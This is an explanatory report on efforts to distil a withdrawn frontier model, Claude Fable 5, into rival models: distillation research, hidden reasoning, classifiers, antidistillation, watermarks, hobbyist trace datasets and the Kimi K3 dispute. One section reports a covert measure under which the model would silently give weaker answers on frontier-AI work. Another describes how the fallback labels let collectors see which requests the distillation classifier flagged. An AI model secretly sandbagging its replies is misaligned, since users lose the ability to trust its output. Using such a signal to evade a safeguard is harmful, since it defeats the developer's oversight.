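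Lambert thinks that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, has a real but shrinking effect. In his account, developers use a rival's answers mainly during fine-tuning or just before it, in sets of around a million prompts, to give a model its initial habits of reasoning. They then spend a long time generating and filtering more data, and follow that with extensive reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning now contributes much more to final performance than it used to, so distillation's share has fallen, and he expects it to keep falling. Distillation also explains, in his view, why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, since a model picks up phrases that recur in the answers it is trained on.

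Others agree with him. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post dated the day Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, calls a frontier model's output a fantastic start for reasoning but far from the main driver of progress at Chinese labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing this output would set some of those labs back temporarily and would most affect the independent ones, which lack the data that big technology companies have.

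Good evidence suggests that a stronger teacher helps smaller models. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a comparison in which a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 71.55, against 58.45 for a counterpart trained by reinforcement learning alone. Mistral's equivalent figures were much closer, at 60.71 and 58.91. But in both cases the company owned the teacher, so these results don't establish that a company needs a rival's model to improve its best one.

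Raoof and colleagues' experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model are the closest test of Lambert's account. Without further training, the model averaged 2.7% on three agent tests, and reinforcement learning alone raised that only to 3.6%. Training on a teacher's traces raised it to 15.1%, and adding reinforcement learning brought it to 21.7%. Because reinforcement learning added 6.6 points after training on traces but less than one point without it, it makes little sense to split the total gain between the two methods. On a wider set of seven tests, training on 10,000 traces followed by reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks averaged 27.9%, about the same as the 27.4% from training on 100,000 traces alone.

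That supports Lambert's view of distillation as a seed, but it also makes a short release more useful to a rival. If 10,000 traces and some reinforcement learning can replace 100,000 traces, a prepared operation could have collected enough from Fable 5 in three days.

The stronger argument against a large effect is that the seed needn't come from Fable 5. Raoof and colleagues used GLM 4.7, an open-weight model, which was a better teacher than the strongest closed model they tried. A developer who missed the three days in June could have used another teacher for ordinary programming and mathematics, and perhaps lost nothing.

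This doesn't hold for problems that the other available teachers can't solve. Lambert himself thinks distillation is likely to be very useful when a developer moves into a new field, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A rival would have got the most from Fable 5 by collecting its solutions to such problems. The results with 817 and 1,000 examples suggest that the rival might not have needed many solutions if its model already had the background knowledge.

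## What the developer withheld while the model was public

Anthropic didn't show users Fable 5's full reasoning, so the text they saved in June was less useful for training than you would expect from its quantity. Anthropic also tried to detect people who were collecting answers to train on, and it kept everyone's traffic for a month.

### Why an answer teaches less than the reasoning behind it

Suppose somebody asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, meaning the largest whole number that divides both. The answer is 21. One way to find it is to divide the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and carry on until nothing is left over:

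1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Fine-tuning on saved text that contains only "21" makes the student more likely to write "21" after this question, which hardly helps with any other pair of numbers. If the text includes the three divisions, the student also becomes more likely to divide and carry the remainder forward, which works for every pair. A student that writes out the steps can also read them back as it works toward the answer, whereas one trained on bare answers learns to skip the steps and guess.

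Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured the difference. They put 10,000 questions to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose reasoning anyone can read, and trained two small student models on the results, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The tests covered mathematics (MATH500), mixed physics, chemistry and mathematics (JEEBench), and programming (LiveCodeBench). Scores are percentages, with Qwen's first and Llama's second.

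| Training text | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2 / 42.1 | 28.3 / 16.6 | 28.9 / 13.1 |
| Answers only | 61.0 / 44.0 | 21.6 / 17.2 | 25.4 / 9.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 / 45.8 | 24.0 / 18.2 | 25.6 / 11.7 |
| Full reasoning and answers | 72.2 / 59.6 | 43.7 / 23.8 | 33.2 / 9.8 |

Training on answers alone lowered Qwen's scores on every test, and adding summaries recovered very little. Training on the full reasoning raised its JEEBench score by more than 15 points. Llama gained 17.5 points on MATH500 from full reasoning, but only 3.7 from summaries. Its programming score fell whatever it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues think the mathematical style of the reasoning didn't suit the programming test.

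Training on summaries of a teacher's reasoning can even make a student model worse. When the teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, a hosted model that returns only summaries of its reasoning, Qwen scored 68.4% on MATH500 after training on answers alone and 19.8% after training on summaries and answers. This is probably because the summaries often mention a calculation without including it, and Qwen learned to skip calculations in the same way.

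### What users saw of Fable 5's reasoning

No setting returns Fable 5's raw reasoning, according to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation. By default, the API omits the reasoning. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. They can't turn the reasoning off, and they pay the output price for all of it, whether or not they see a summary. Fable 5 may refuse attempts to make it write out its internal reasoning in its answer.

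That page also covers models released since June, so some of these details may be newer than the release window. But Anthropic's *Migration guide* for moving from an older model to Fable 5 has the same rule about raw reasoning. Text labelled as reasoning in a saved Fable 5 session, including the reasoning field in a public dataset of such sessions, should therefore be a summary at most.

This reduces the earlier estimates of what a collector could have saved. Suppose three quarters of the 2.56 billion tokens in the cautious estimate were reasoning. The collector would have paid for all of them but received only 640 million tokens of answers. Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 mini's summaries at a little under a quarter of the length of the reasoning they replace. At that ratio, summaries would have added about 460 million tokens, bringing the total to 1.1 billion. The collector would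 have had less than half the text, and the missing part would have been the most useful for training.

Hiding the reasoning protects less when a model works as an agent. The user's computer carries out each command, so the model must send its commands in readable form, and the trace includes the results. A saved programming session shows which files Fable 5 opened, what it changed, which tests failed and what it tried next. A student model could learn a good deal from that about how to work, without seeing any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this kind of work, so their results probably overstate the protection for long programming tasks, where Fable 5 was furthest ahead.

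### The distillation classifier

Anthropic guarded against distillation because somebody could copy Fable 5's abilities into another model and release it without safeguards. The classifier treated suspected attempts like requests about cybersecurity, sending them to Opus 4.8 or blocking them. According to Anthropic's system card, programmers whose requests it blocked received the category of reason for the block, and those who had opted in to a fallback got a response labelled as coming from Opus 4.8. People collecting answers for distillation could therefore separate the two models' answers and see which of their requests the classifier had flagged.

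It's hard to tell how well this worked. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, and gave test results for the cybersecurity classifiers. It gave no comparable results for distillation. Zhipu's failed attempt to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity is evidence that the cybersecurity safeguards worked, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a case where blocking a whole subject made sense. Distillation is harder for a classifier to detect, because a mathematician and a rival company may ask for the same proof in the same words.

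Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, a figure that combines all the classifiers. Anthropic published it on launch day, so it must come mainly from earlier testing and use and can't cover the full three days. It also counts sessions regardless of length, so a single question counts the same as a ten-hour programming job.

The figure is no guide to how many collectors the classifier caught. Let *b* be the share of sessions that belong to collectors, *c* the fraction of those sessions in which a safeguard triggers, and *f* the same fraction for everybody else. The overall rate is

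rate = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

If one session in a thousand belongs to a collector and safeguards trigger in 4% of the others, the overall trigger rate is under 5% whether the classifier misses every collector (3.996%) or catches them all (4.096%).

The figure does show that ordinary users mostly got the real model. The answers in conversations that resellers recorded would therefore have come mostly from Fable 5, as long as the reseller was honest about which model it was selling.

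### Thirty days of records

Anthropic also required that all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic through cloud companies, be kept for 30 days. It promised not to train on these records, to log every time a person looked at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic still requires data retention for Fable 5.2, a later version.

Retention helps Anthropic detect attacks spread over many requests, which was one of its stated reasons for the policy, though it withholds nothing from the user. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic would have kept requests made on 9–12 June until 9–12 July, long enough to search them for patterns and close accounts before and after the model returned.

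### The invisible safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that Anthropic's launch post didn't mention. In a passage of the original system card that Willison reproduced, Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Its examples were systems for preparing and running a new model's initial training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively.

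Anthropic listed three ways to do this: changing the prompt, using *steering vectors* (numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour), or using *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which trains only a small number of the model's parameters. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would work on people who ignored the terms. It worried that faster progress at other developers would produce equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards.

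Researchers objected mainly to the secrecy. Willison disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research its developer doesn't want. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even oversensitive ones, but called the hidden measure the damaging part. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called it "shockingly hostile", as The Decoder reported. The secrecy also meant that a researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 couldn't tell whether the idea was bad, the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened the reply.

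Anthropic backed down on its covert capability limits within about a day. Goldman (2026) reported the change on the afternoon of 10 June in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic apologised and told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Its account for developers announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the statement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June.

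The hidden measure applied to requests for engineering help with frontier AI development. Goldman and The Decoder described limits on AI research and on training competing models, but WinBuzzer (2026) wrongly described a safeguard against distillation, which involves copying Claude's answers. The original system card lists distillation among the subjects where users *would* see the safeguard, and the launch post promised a notice for distillation from the first day. The revision of 11 June changed only the safeguard for frontier AI development. The two safeguards are easy to confuse because both are aimed at rivals.

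As WinBuzzer pointed out, people can probe a visible safeguard more easily, and Anthropic may flag more harmless requests while it improves the classifier. The hidden version, though, would have had very little effect on someone collecting the model's answers. If 0.03% of a campaign's 640,000 requests had triggered it, the campaign would have unknowingly collected 192 weakened answers. A campaign focused on AI engineering would have collected more, but only until Anthropic made the safeguard visible.

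### Making answers harder to learn from

Anthropic did not say that it secretly weakened answers to suspected distillers. Researchers have studied something similar called *antidistillation*, which means producing text that a person can use but a student model learns little from.

*Antidistillation sampling* chooses a teacher model's words partly by how much they are expected to harm a student model trained on them. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. They think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial product. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), earlier methods of this kind also leave visible oddities in the text, so a collector might notice them and discard the answers. That paper proposes targeting the sentences that the rest of the reasoning depends on most, which made students worse while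 keeping the text coherent.

A gentler approach is to reorganise the reasoning without removing its information. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, trained a small model to do this. It cuts self-talk from the teacher's reasoning and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on the reformulated reasoning scored 46.88% on AIME 2024, compared with 54.17% after training on the original. The difference is about two problems in 30, so the student still learned most of what it would have learned from the original reasoning.

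Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) report the largest effect in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They had a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning while keeping the answer correct. To find good rewriting instructions, they had a model propose several, trained trial students on the rewritten text and measured how far each student's accuracy fell. The model then used those scores to propose better instructions. The best instructions reduced students' accuracy by up to 61% and left it below 20% on two mathematics tests, with larger drops for more capable students.

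The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one test and 22% on the other because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. The rewriting model had 120 billion parameters and the teacher had 7 billion. Anthropic couldn't count on the same gain with Fable 5, because it had no more capable model to do the rewriting. Rewriting every response would also take extra computing, and users who read the reasoning to check an answer would see a version designed to be poor training material for other models.

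All these methods were designed for visible reasoning, but Fable 5's reasoning was already hidden. A developer can't easily extend them to finished work, because paying customers need programs that run and proofs that include their steps. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences, including summaries, lost much of their effect after the student model went through reinforcement learning. Their student models had at most 3 billion parameters and worked only on mathematics, so the result may not hold for a large company's model.

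### Watermarks

A watermark lets someone with a secret key estimate later whether a text came from a particular model, but it doesn't stop anyone from collecting the text or training on it.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could equally well be "overcast" or "grey", and a model normally uses a random number to choose. With the watermark, the choice depends on the key and the few preceding words instead. Readers can't see the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more often than they would by chance. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

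A simplified version shows how much text this takes. The key gives every possible next word a score of 0 or 1, which changes with the preceding words and looks random. The model draws two words using its normal probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or either if they tie. In ordinary text, half the words score 1. In watermarked text, the chance that a word scores 1 is

3/4 − (1/4) × Σ *p*(*v*)²,

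where *p*(*v*) is the probability the model gives to each possible word *v*. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 0.5, the sum is 0.5 and the chance is 0.625. After "2 + 2 =", the model is nearly certain to write "4", so the sum is close to 1 and the chance is 0.5, the same as in ordinary text.

To detect the watermark, someone averages the scores over *n* words. In ordinary text, this average typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.5/√*n*. If every word is an even choice between two, 256 words are enough to put the average four times that distance above 0.5. If only one word in ten offers such a choice and the rest are fixed, the same confidence takes 25,600 words.

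Code leaves a model few free choices outside comments and other arbitrary wording, because a program breaks if the model writes the wrong term. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark for this reason. Much of the most valuable material from Fable 5 would therefore have been hard to identify even with a watermark.

The key favours the same word whenever the same words come before it, so a student model trained on enough watermarked text could in principle learn this preference without having the key. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues tested a related method that favours a secret set of tokens. With 20 test questions, they detected the watermark in 88% of trials on a small Qwen student, but in no trials on two larger Llama students. Their method also reduced the teacher's accuracy from 88.76% to 71.15%, whereas Anthropic has seen no effect on quality from its own watermark.

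They had much more success with a planted phrase. They hid a secret pairing of a trigger and a response in 10% of the teacher's traces, then checked whether students gave the response when shown the trigger. With 20 questions, this identified all three students in at least 99% of trials, with false alarms in at most 2%. Unlike this method, Claude's watermark plants no phrases and carries nothing that identifies a customer.

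Anthropic announced its watermark on 14 August 2026. Claude models launched since 2 August have had it from the start, and Anthropic has since added it to older ones, including Fable 5, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The timing matters for a remark about watermarks that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made in the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, because the answers that users saved between 9 and 12 June predate the watermark. Nobody can use it to show whether another model learned from those answers.

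## The published Fable 5 traces and the models trained on them

Within days of the withdrawal, hobbyists had posted saved Fable 5 sessions on Hugging Face and trained small models on them. Most of these models used the same collection, *Fable-5-traces*, from a group called Glint Research.

### The Glint collection

The collection has 4,665 records from 60 Claude Code sessions, according to *Fable-5-traces*, the cloud company ThakiCloud's guide to using it. Each record pairs some context with what the model did next. In 3,799 records (81%), the next step was a tool call, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. In the other 866, the next step was text.

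Most of the published trace data comes from one developer's work over one week. In *Qwable v1*, lordx64 lists web and game development, a multiplayer shooter, a fluid simulation, server code and scripts for training language models. When converting the records into training data, lordx64 had to remove 204 occurrences of live access keys for Groq, a company that runs AI models for customers. The developer had published these keys along with Fable 5's output.

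The completion, the model's part of each record, averages about 3,700 characters. The completions total 17.3 million characters, or about 4.3 million tokens at four characters per token. Those tokens would cost about $216 at Fable 5's output price, and input and hidden reasoning would have added to the cost. The cautious estimate for a large collection campaign was 2.56 billion tokens, almost 600 times as many.

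Each of the 4,665 records is a single step in a task. Raoof and colleagues counted whole attempts at a task, and used 10,000 of them in their smaller experiments. The comparable number here is closer to 60, or somewhat more if the developer gave Fable 5 several tasks in one session.

The context averages about 6,600 characters, perhaps 1,650 tokens, which is very little for a long programming session. Many records begin with a note that the earlier part is missing. A student model may therefore train on Fable 5's edit to a file without the instruction or error message that led to it.

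### The added reasoning

Each record also has a reasoning field, with a median length of about 2,365 characters. According to lordx64, Glint added this field afterwards, because the API had delivered reasoning blocks with a signature but no readable text. The text is therefore probably not Fable 5's own reasoning, although ThakiCloud treats it as such.

Other users found the same gap. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening Claude Code's saved session logs and finding a 600-character signature where the reasoning should have been. The signature is an encrypted form of the reasoning, and only Anthropic has the key. On the discussion page of another early collection, armand0e's *claude-fable-5-claude-code*, a user asked why the thinking content was empty.

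lordx64 isn't consistent about this. The notes on a second model, lordx64's *Qwable v2*, call the source data signature-verified captures of Fable 5. A signature may be good evidence that a session took place, but without Anthropic's key an outsider can't use it to check reasoning that somebody has filled in. McCanna mentions that customers can get full reasoning through an enterprise agreement. Anthropic's documentation rules that out for Fable 5's raw reasoning, and there is no sign that Glint had such an agreement anyway. The likeliest explanation is that another model read each record and wrote a plausible reason for the step.

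Suppose Fable 5 opened a settings file while fixing a bug. Anyone who sees that step can supply a reason for it, such as checking which port the server uses, but Fable 5 may actually have ruled out two other causes of the bug first. A student model trained on the supplied reason learns to justify a step that another model has already chosen, in the style of whoever wrote the justification. In use, the student has to reason before choosing a step, which is harder.

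The completions seem to include this added text, and it takes up well over half of their length, so most of the training goes into imitating text that Fable 5 may never have written. Without it, roughly 1,300 characters per record remain, or 1.6 million tokens in total, worth about $78. (This compares a median with an average, so it is only a rough figure.)

Some of the remaining text may not be Fable 5's exact words either. According to Matrix's *Fable 5 as an agent*, replies the model wrote between tool calls started coming back as rewritten summaries within hours of launch. Matrix found this summarization feature described in Amazon's documentation. The tool calls are the most trustworthy part of the collection, because a command has to arrive intact for the user's computer to run it.

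### Copies, mergers and dates

Claude Code saves every session to the user's disk, so people who never planned to collect training data had traces on their computers after 12 June. lordx64 credits a group called TeichAI with gathering 953 raw sessions, which Glint then built on.

Other people soon reposted Glint's work. CompactAI, writing for Glint in *Glint Research*, asked the owner of a byte-for-byte copy to delete it or credit Glint, and mentioned "a bunch of other copies floating around". CompactAI didn't feel like sending a formal copyright notice.

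Later sets combined earlier ones. For Qwable v2, lordx64 added 5,183 records from a larger Glint release to the first set, for a total of 9,842. lordx64 acknowledges that both halves come from the same few hundred sessions, so Qwable v2 had less new material to learn from than the doubled count suggests. A comparison of digital fingerprints found no overlap between the halves, but it could miss shared sessions because the halves format them differently and changing a single character completely changes a fingerprint.

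*Fable5 Dataset*, a software package published by KingLabsA, loads six public sources of Fable 5 traces, including Glint's and armand0e's. KingLabsA describes it as part of a family of projects built from 210,000 real agent traces. Adding such totals together would be a mistake, because nobody has worked out how many of the traces are copies.

Any genuine Fable 5 data already online between 12 June and 1 July must come from the first release, because nobody could use the model in that period. This includes Glint's collection, which lordx64 had finished training on by 15 June, and both halves of the data for Qwable v2, which came out on 27 June. lordx64 dates the suspension to 22 June, but it happened on 12 June.

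One small set of chats has timestamps from 11 June, about eight seconds apart. Its prompts combine stock questions with different jobs and moods for the person asking. For example, a security researcher and a graduate student ask about the same blood test in nearly the same words. This looks like the work of a script. At that rate, the set's 468 exchanges would have taken about an hour to collect. The collector labelled 115 of them as decoys, and whoever converted the set for training left those out.

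Later collections are harder to assign to one period. Glint Research's *Trace Intake* invites people to upload their saved sessions with Fable 5 and five other Claude models, and sorts the files by model. Because someone could upload a June session in September, a set published after 1 July may mix sessions from both periods. Only the timestamps inside the sessions could separate the two, provided nobody has changed or removed those timestamps.

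### What the trained models can do

lordx64 made Qwable v1 in 14 hours on one rented chip, for about $70. The starting point was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.7. lordx64 is open about this, and attributes Qwable's reasoning to Opus 4.7 and only its use of tools to Fable 5. According to lordx64, Qwable v1 outperforms the plain Qwen model at programming with tools, but the results of every benchmark on the list are still pending.

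The notes on Qwable v2 give one easily misunderstood number for v1, 42.9% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems. This is the share of valid runs (109 of 254) in which the model made some change to the code. Nobody had yet tested whether the changes solved the problems. In the other 145 runs, the model began a tool call and stopped before finishing it.

Qwable v2 cost about $190, plus $200 for a run that a billing problem cut off near the end. In a few spot checks, the model used Claude Code's real tool names and fields, where v1 had invented similar ones. It had clearly learned something from the traces, but Anthropic publishes those tool definitions, so anyone could get them without Fable 5.

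*Qwen3-32B-Fable-Distill* (Ebumping, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 4,207 examples and published on 15 June. Ebumping removed examples without reasoning. If the examples came from Glint's collection, this kept the text least likely to be Fable 5's. Ebumping reports no test scores.

Empero, another developer, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,585 Fable records and 111 examples from GPT-5.5. In Empero's own review, about 27 of 34 answers were clean and correct. Empero didn't put the same questions to the original Qwen model, so the review doesn't show what the training changed.

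Two developers did publish scores from before and after. AnkitAI, in *Parable Qwen3 8B Claude Fable 5*, reports results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Glint's traces and some GPT-5.5 material. Its loss on unseen examples of the same kind fell from 2.162 to 0.712. Loss here is the average of −ln *q* over the correct tokens, so the student's typical probability for the right token rose from

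e^(−2.162) = 0.12 to e^(−0.712) = 0.49.

The student became much better at predicting what came next in the traces but slightly worse at *function calling*, which means choosing the right function for a request and filling in its details. Its accuracy on 1,000 test items fell from 93.7% to 90.3%, and it did worse in all four categories. AnkitAI recommends the original model for accurate tool calls and says the new one offers "the reasoning voice". The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT had the same weakness.

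Achilles1089 reports a better result in *fable coder 35B A3B*. The model's score rose from 73.0% to 78.2% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and stayed at 90.2% on HumanEval, another set of short programming problems. The training sessions came from both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and the developer kept only those where the finished code passed its tests or built successfully. The gain could therefore come from either teacher, from the filtering, or partly from luck, since the model had one attempt per problem. After an earlier round of training on a filtered set, the HumanEval score had dropped to 71.3%.

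This model was also trained from one whose refusals had been removed. US labs worry about models that have some of Claude's habits and none of its safeguards, and this is a small example. Judging by these scores, though, the habits haven't added much.

| Developer | Base model | Fable 5 data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lordx64 (v1) | Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 4,659 records | Benchmarks pending | – | – |
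| lordx64 (v2) | Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 9,842 records | Benchmarks pending | – | – |
| Ebumping | Qwen3, 32 billion | 4,207 examples | None | – | – |
| Empero | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | About 4,585 records | Own review of 34 answers | – | About 27 correct |
| AnkitAI | Qwen3, 8 billion | Glint's traces, with GPT-5.5 material | Function calling | 93.7% | 90.3% |
| Achilles1089 | Qwen3.6, 35 billion | Mixed with Opus 4.8 | MBPP | 73.0% | 78.2% |

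A popular 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen with "Fable" in its name also has higher reported scores than its base model on six of seven short-answer tests. The largest gain is on easy science questions, from 80.3% to 87.9%. But its maker changed other things too, including how it refuses requests. The tests also don't cover long programming tasks, where Fable 5 had its clearest lead.

ThakiCloud expected that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Glint's traces could partly reproduce Fable 5's use of tools, and suggested using such models in South Korea where security rules forbid outside AI services. None of these results support that expectation. A proper test would compare the trained model with a second one trained on a different model's solutions to the same tasks, because any gain might otherwise come from training on tool use in general. Nobody has published such a test for these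 traces.

### What a model's name is worth

One developer set out to show how little it takes to make such a model look impressive. The developer trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on ten traces, five from Fable 5 and five from a Kimi model. The training took about three minutes on a desktop machine. The developer then published the model with a polished description, a generated banner and a confident announcement, and later explained how it had been made and pointed out that none of the individual claims had been false.

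Ten traces might have changed the model's habits a little, but the developer deliberately published no scores. A buyer or government official who saw only the model's name could not have told it from a serious attempt at distillation.

At the other extreme, JinglanWeb3's *QwenFable* advertises a model trained on 105 trillion tokens from Claude Mythos and Fable 5. That much text would cost $5.25 billion at Fable 5's output price. There are no scores for this model either. JinglanWeb3 calls it Qwable 27B, but Empero also uses the name Qwable for its model, so the name doesn't identify a single developer or method.

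### Collections that nobody has published

Most people who published traces were hobbyists who had a few dozen or a few hundred sessions and wanted others to use them. A company that had collected 640,000 answers would have good reason to keep them private, since publishing them would help its competitors and give Anthropic evidence of a breach of its terms. The public sets therefore can't show whether such a collection exists.

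The hobbyists' weak results are also a poor guide to what a company could do. The hobbyists trained on short excerpts, mostly from one person's projects, with budgets of a few hundred dollars. A company could have chosen its own tasks, kept whole sessions and followed up with reinforcement learning. Evidence that anyone holds such a collection would have to come from Anthropic's records or from a model trained on it.

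## The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 a White House official accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of using Fable 5's answers to develop its new model, Kimi K3. Moonshot could have collected some of those answers during the three days in June, although those days did not come up in much of the argument that followed.

### The accusation and the replies

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, 34 days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and 15 days after Anthropic restored it. K3 was a hosted model at first. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised to publish the weights by 27 July, and it published them late that month.

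On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He said the company had built an internal platform for distilling US models, which switched between several ways of accessing them to avoid detection. He also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, probably for training. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* pointed out that he published no evidence for these claims. *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reported that the US government was investigating both allegations.

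Moonshot didn't answer press enquiries, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically on X, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS", counting from Fable 5's return on 1 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quoted Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, who called the alleged distillation a "heist" of American intellectual property. Several AI experts objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Their objection concerns whether distillation is theft and has no bearing on whether Moonshot did it.

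The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, thanked Kratsios and described illicit distillation as industrial espionage. Her reply, as SiliconANGLE reported it, contained no new facts about K3.

### How close K3 came to Fable 5

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, according to the abstract of Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Anthropic hasn't published Fable 5's size.

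The Intelligence Index and SWE Marathon scores below come from codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the GDPval-AA ratings from *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, and the WebDev Arena ratings from Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

| Test | What it measures | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Nine tests, combined by the firm Artificial Analysis | 57.1 | 59.9 |
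| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work, compared head to head | 1,668 | 1,760 |
| WebDev Arena | Web pages, compared by developers | 1,678 | 1,634 |
| SWE Marathon | Long software tasks, run by Moonshot | 42.0% | 35.0% |

GDPval-AA and WebDev Arena use Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their comparisons. Fable 5's 92-point lead on GDPval-AA means that K3 should win about 37% of the time. On web pages K3 should win about 56%.

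K3's lead on SWE Marathon is probably misleading. Moonshot reports in a footnote that Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, but a task that runs for hours gives the classifiers many more chances to trigger one.

Overall, K3 was close behind Fable 5. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places K3 second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which tests AI agents on office work. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users would notice the gap. K3 was also cheaper to run. Artificial Analysis paid $0.95 per task to test K3 and $2.75 per task to test Fable 5.

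### Access and quantity

Kratsios's sentence is true if Moonshot used any of Fable 5's answers to develop K3. Helberg's word "heist" makes a much stronger claim, that K3 owes its abilities to Fable 5. For that to be true, Moonshot must have had access to the model, collected enough answers, had time to train on them, and gained something substantial that it couldn't have got elsewhere.

The claim that Moonshot had access to Fable 5 is the easiest of these to believe, and Moonshot supplied the best public evidence for it. Its launch post lists Fable 5's scores on SWE Marathon, on a test of training other models and on a set of Moonshot's own programming problems. The SWE Marathon footnote describes the fallbacks in "our evaluation", which suggests that Moonshot ran that test itself. A third party ran Fable 5 on another test, of code for graphics chips. So Moonshot, or somebody working with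 it, had Fable 5's output before 16 July. But developers routinely test their rivals' models, and the footnotes don't give dates. The government hasn't published the accounts, network addresses or dates behind its claim.

Nobody has published a count of Moonshot's exchanges with Fable 5, but Moonshot's reported average of 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude allows a rough estimate. If Moonshot had moved half of that traffic to Fable 5 after a day's delay, it would have collected 250,000 answers in June. The same assumptions give another 750,000 for the first week of July, but that collection would have ended only nine days before K3's release. Kratsios described a platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching US models, which would have made the June collection easier. Some of the answers would have come from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, and that share might have been large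 on long programming tasks.

These quantities are enough to matter. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier produced large gains from a thousand worked solutions or 10,000 agent traces, although the models they trained were far weaker than K3.

### Could answers from June have reached K3 in time?

Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute and co-founder of Snorkel AI, told TechCrunch that Moonshot had no time to distil Fable 5. He said the model had been public only since 1 July, and nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Xian's joke is based on the same date. Both left out the model's earlier public release on 9–12 June, which means the first answers could have reached Moonshot 37 days before K3's release, rather than 15.

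Hancock is surely right that nobody could train a model of K3's size from scratch in two weeks. But Moonshot could have trained a mostly finished model on Fable 5's answers. How much this could have changed the model depends on which training stages remained.

According to the notes in *Kimi K3* by Diogenes / Oratis, Moonshot began with *pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of ordinary text, and then fine-tuned it on example answers. Moonshot next used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions, which it combined into one model by on-policy distillation. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* by genaiassembling explains that there were nine because each of three subjects (general, agentic and coding) had three levels of reasoning effort.

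| Stage | Could Moonshot have used answers from 9–12 June? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Not to any useful extent |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes, if it ran or repeated this stage after 9 June |
| Reinforcement learning of the specialists | Yes, as tasks, model solutions or extra fine-tuning for one specialist; no live grading while Fable 5 was off |
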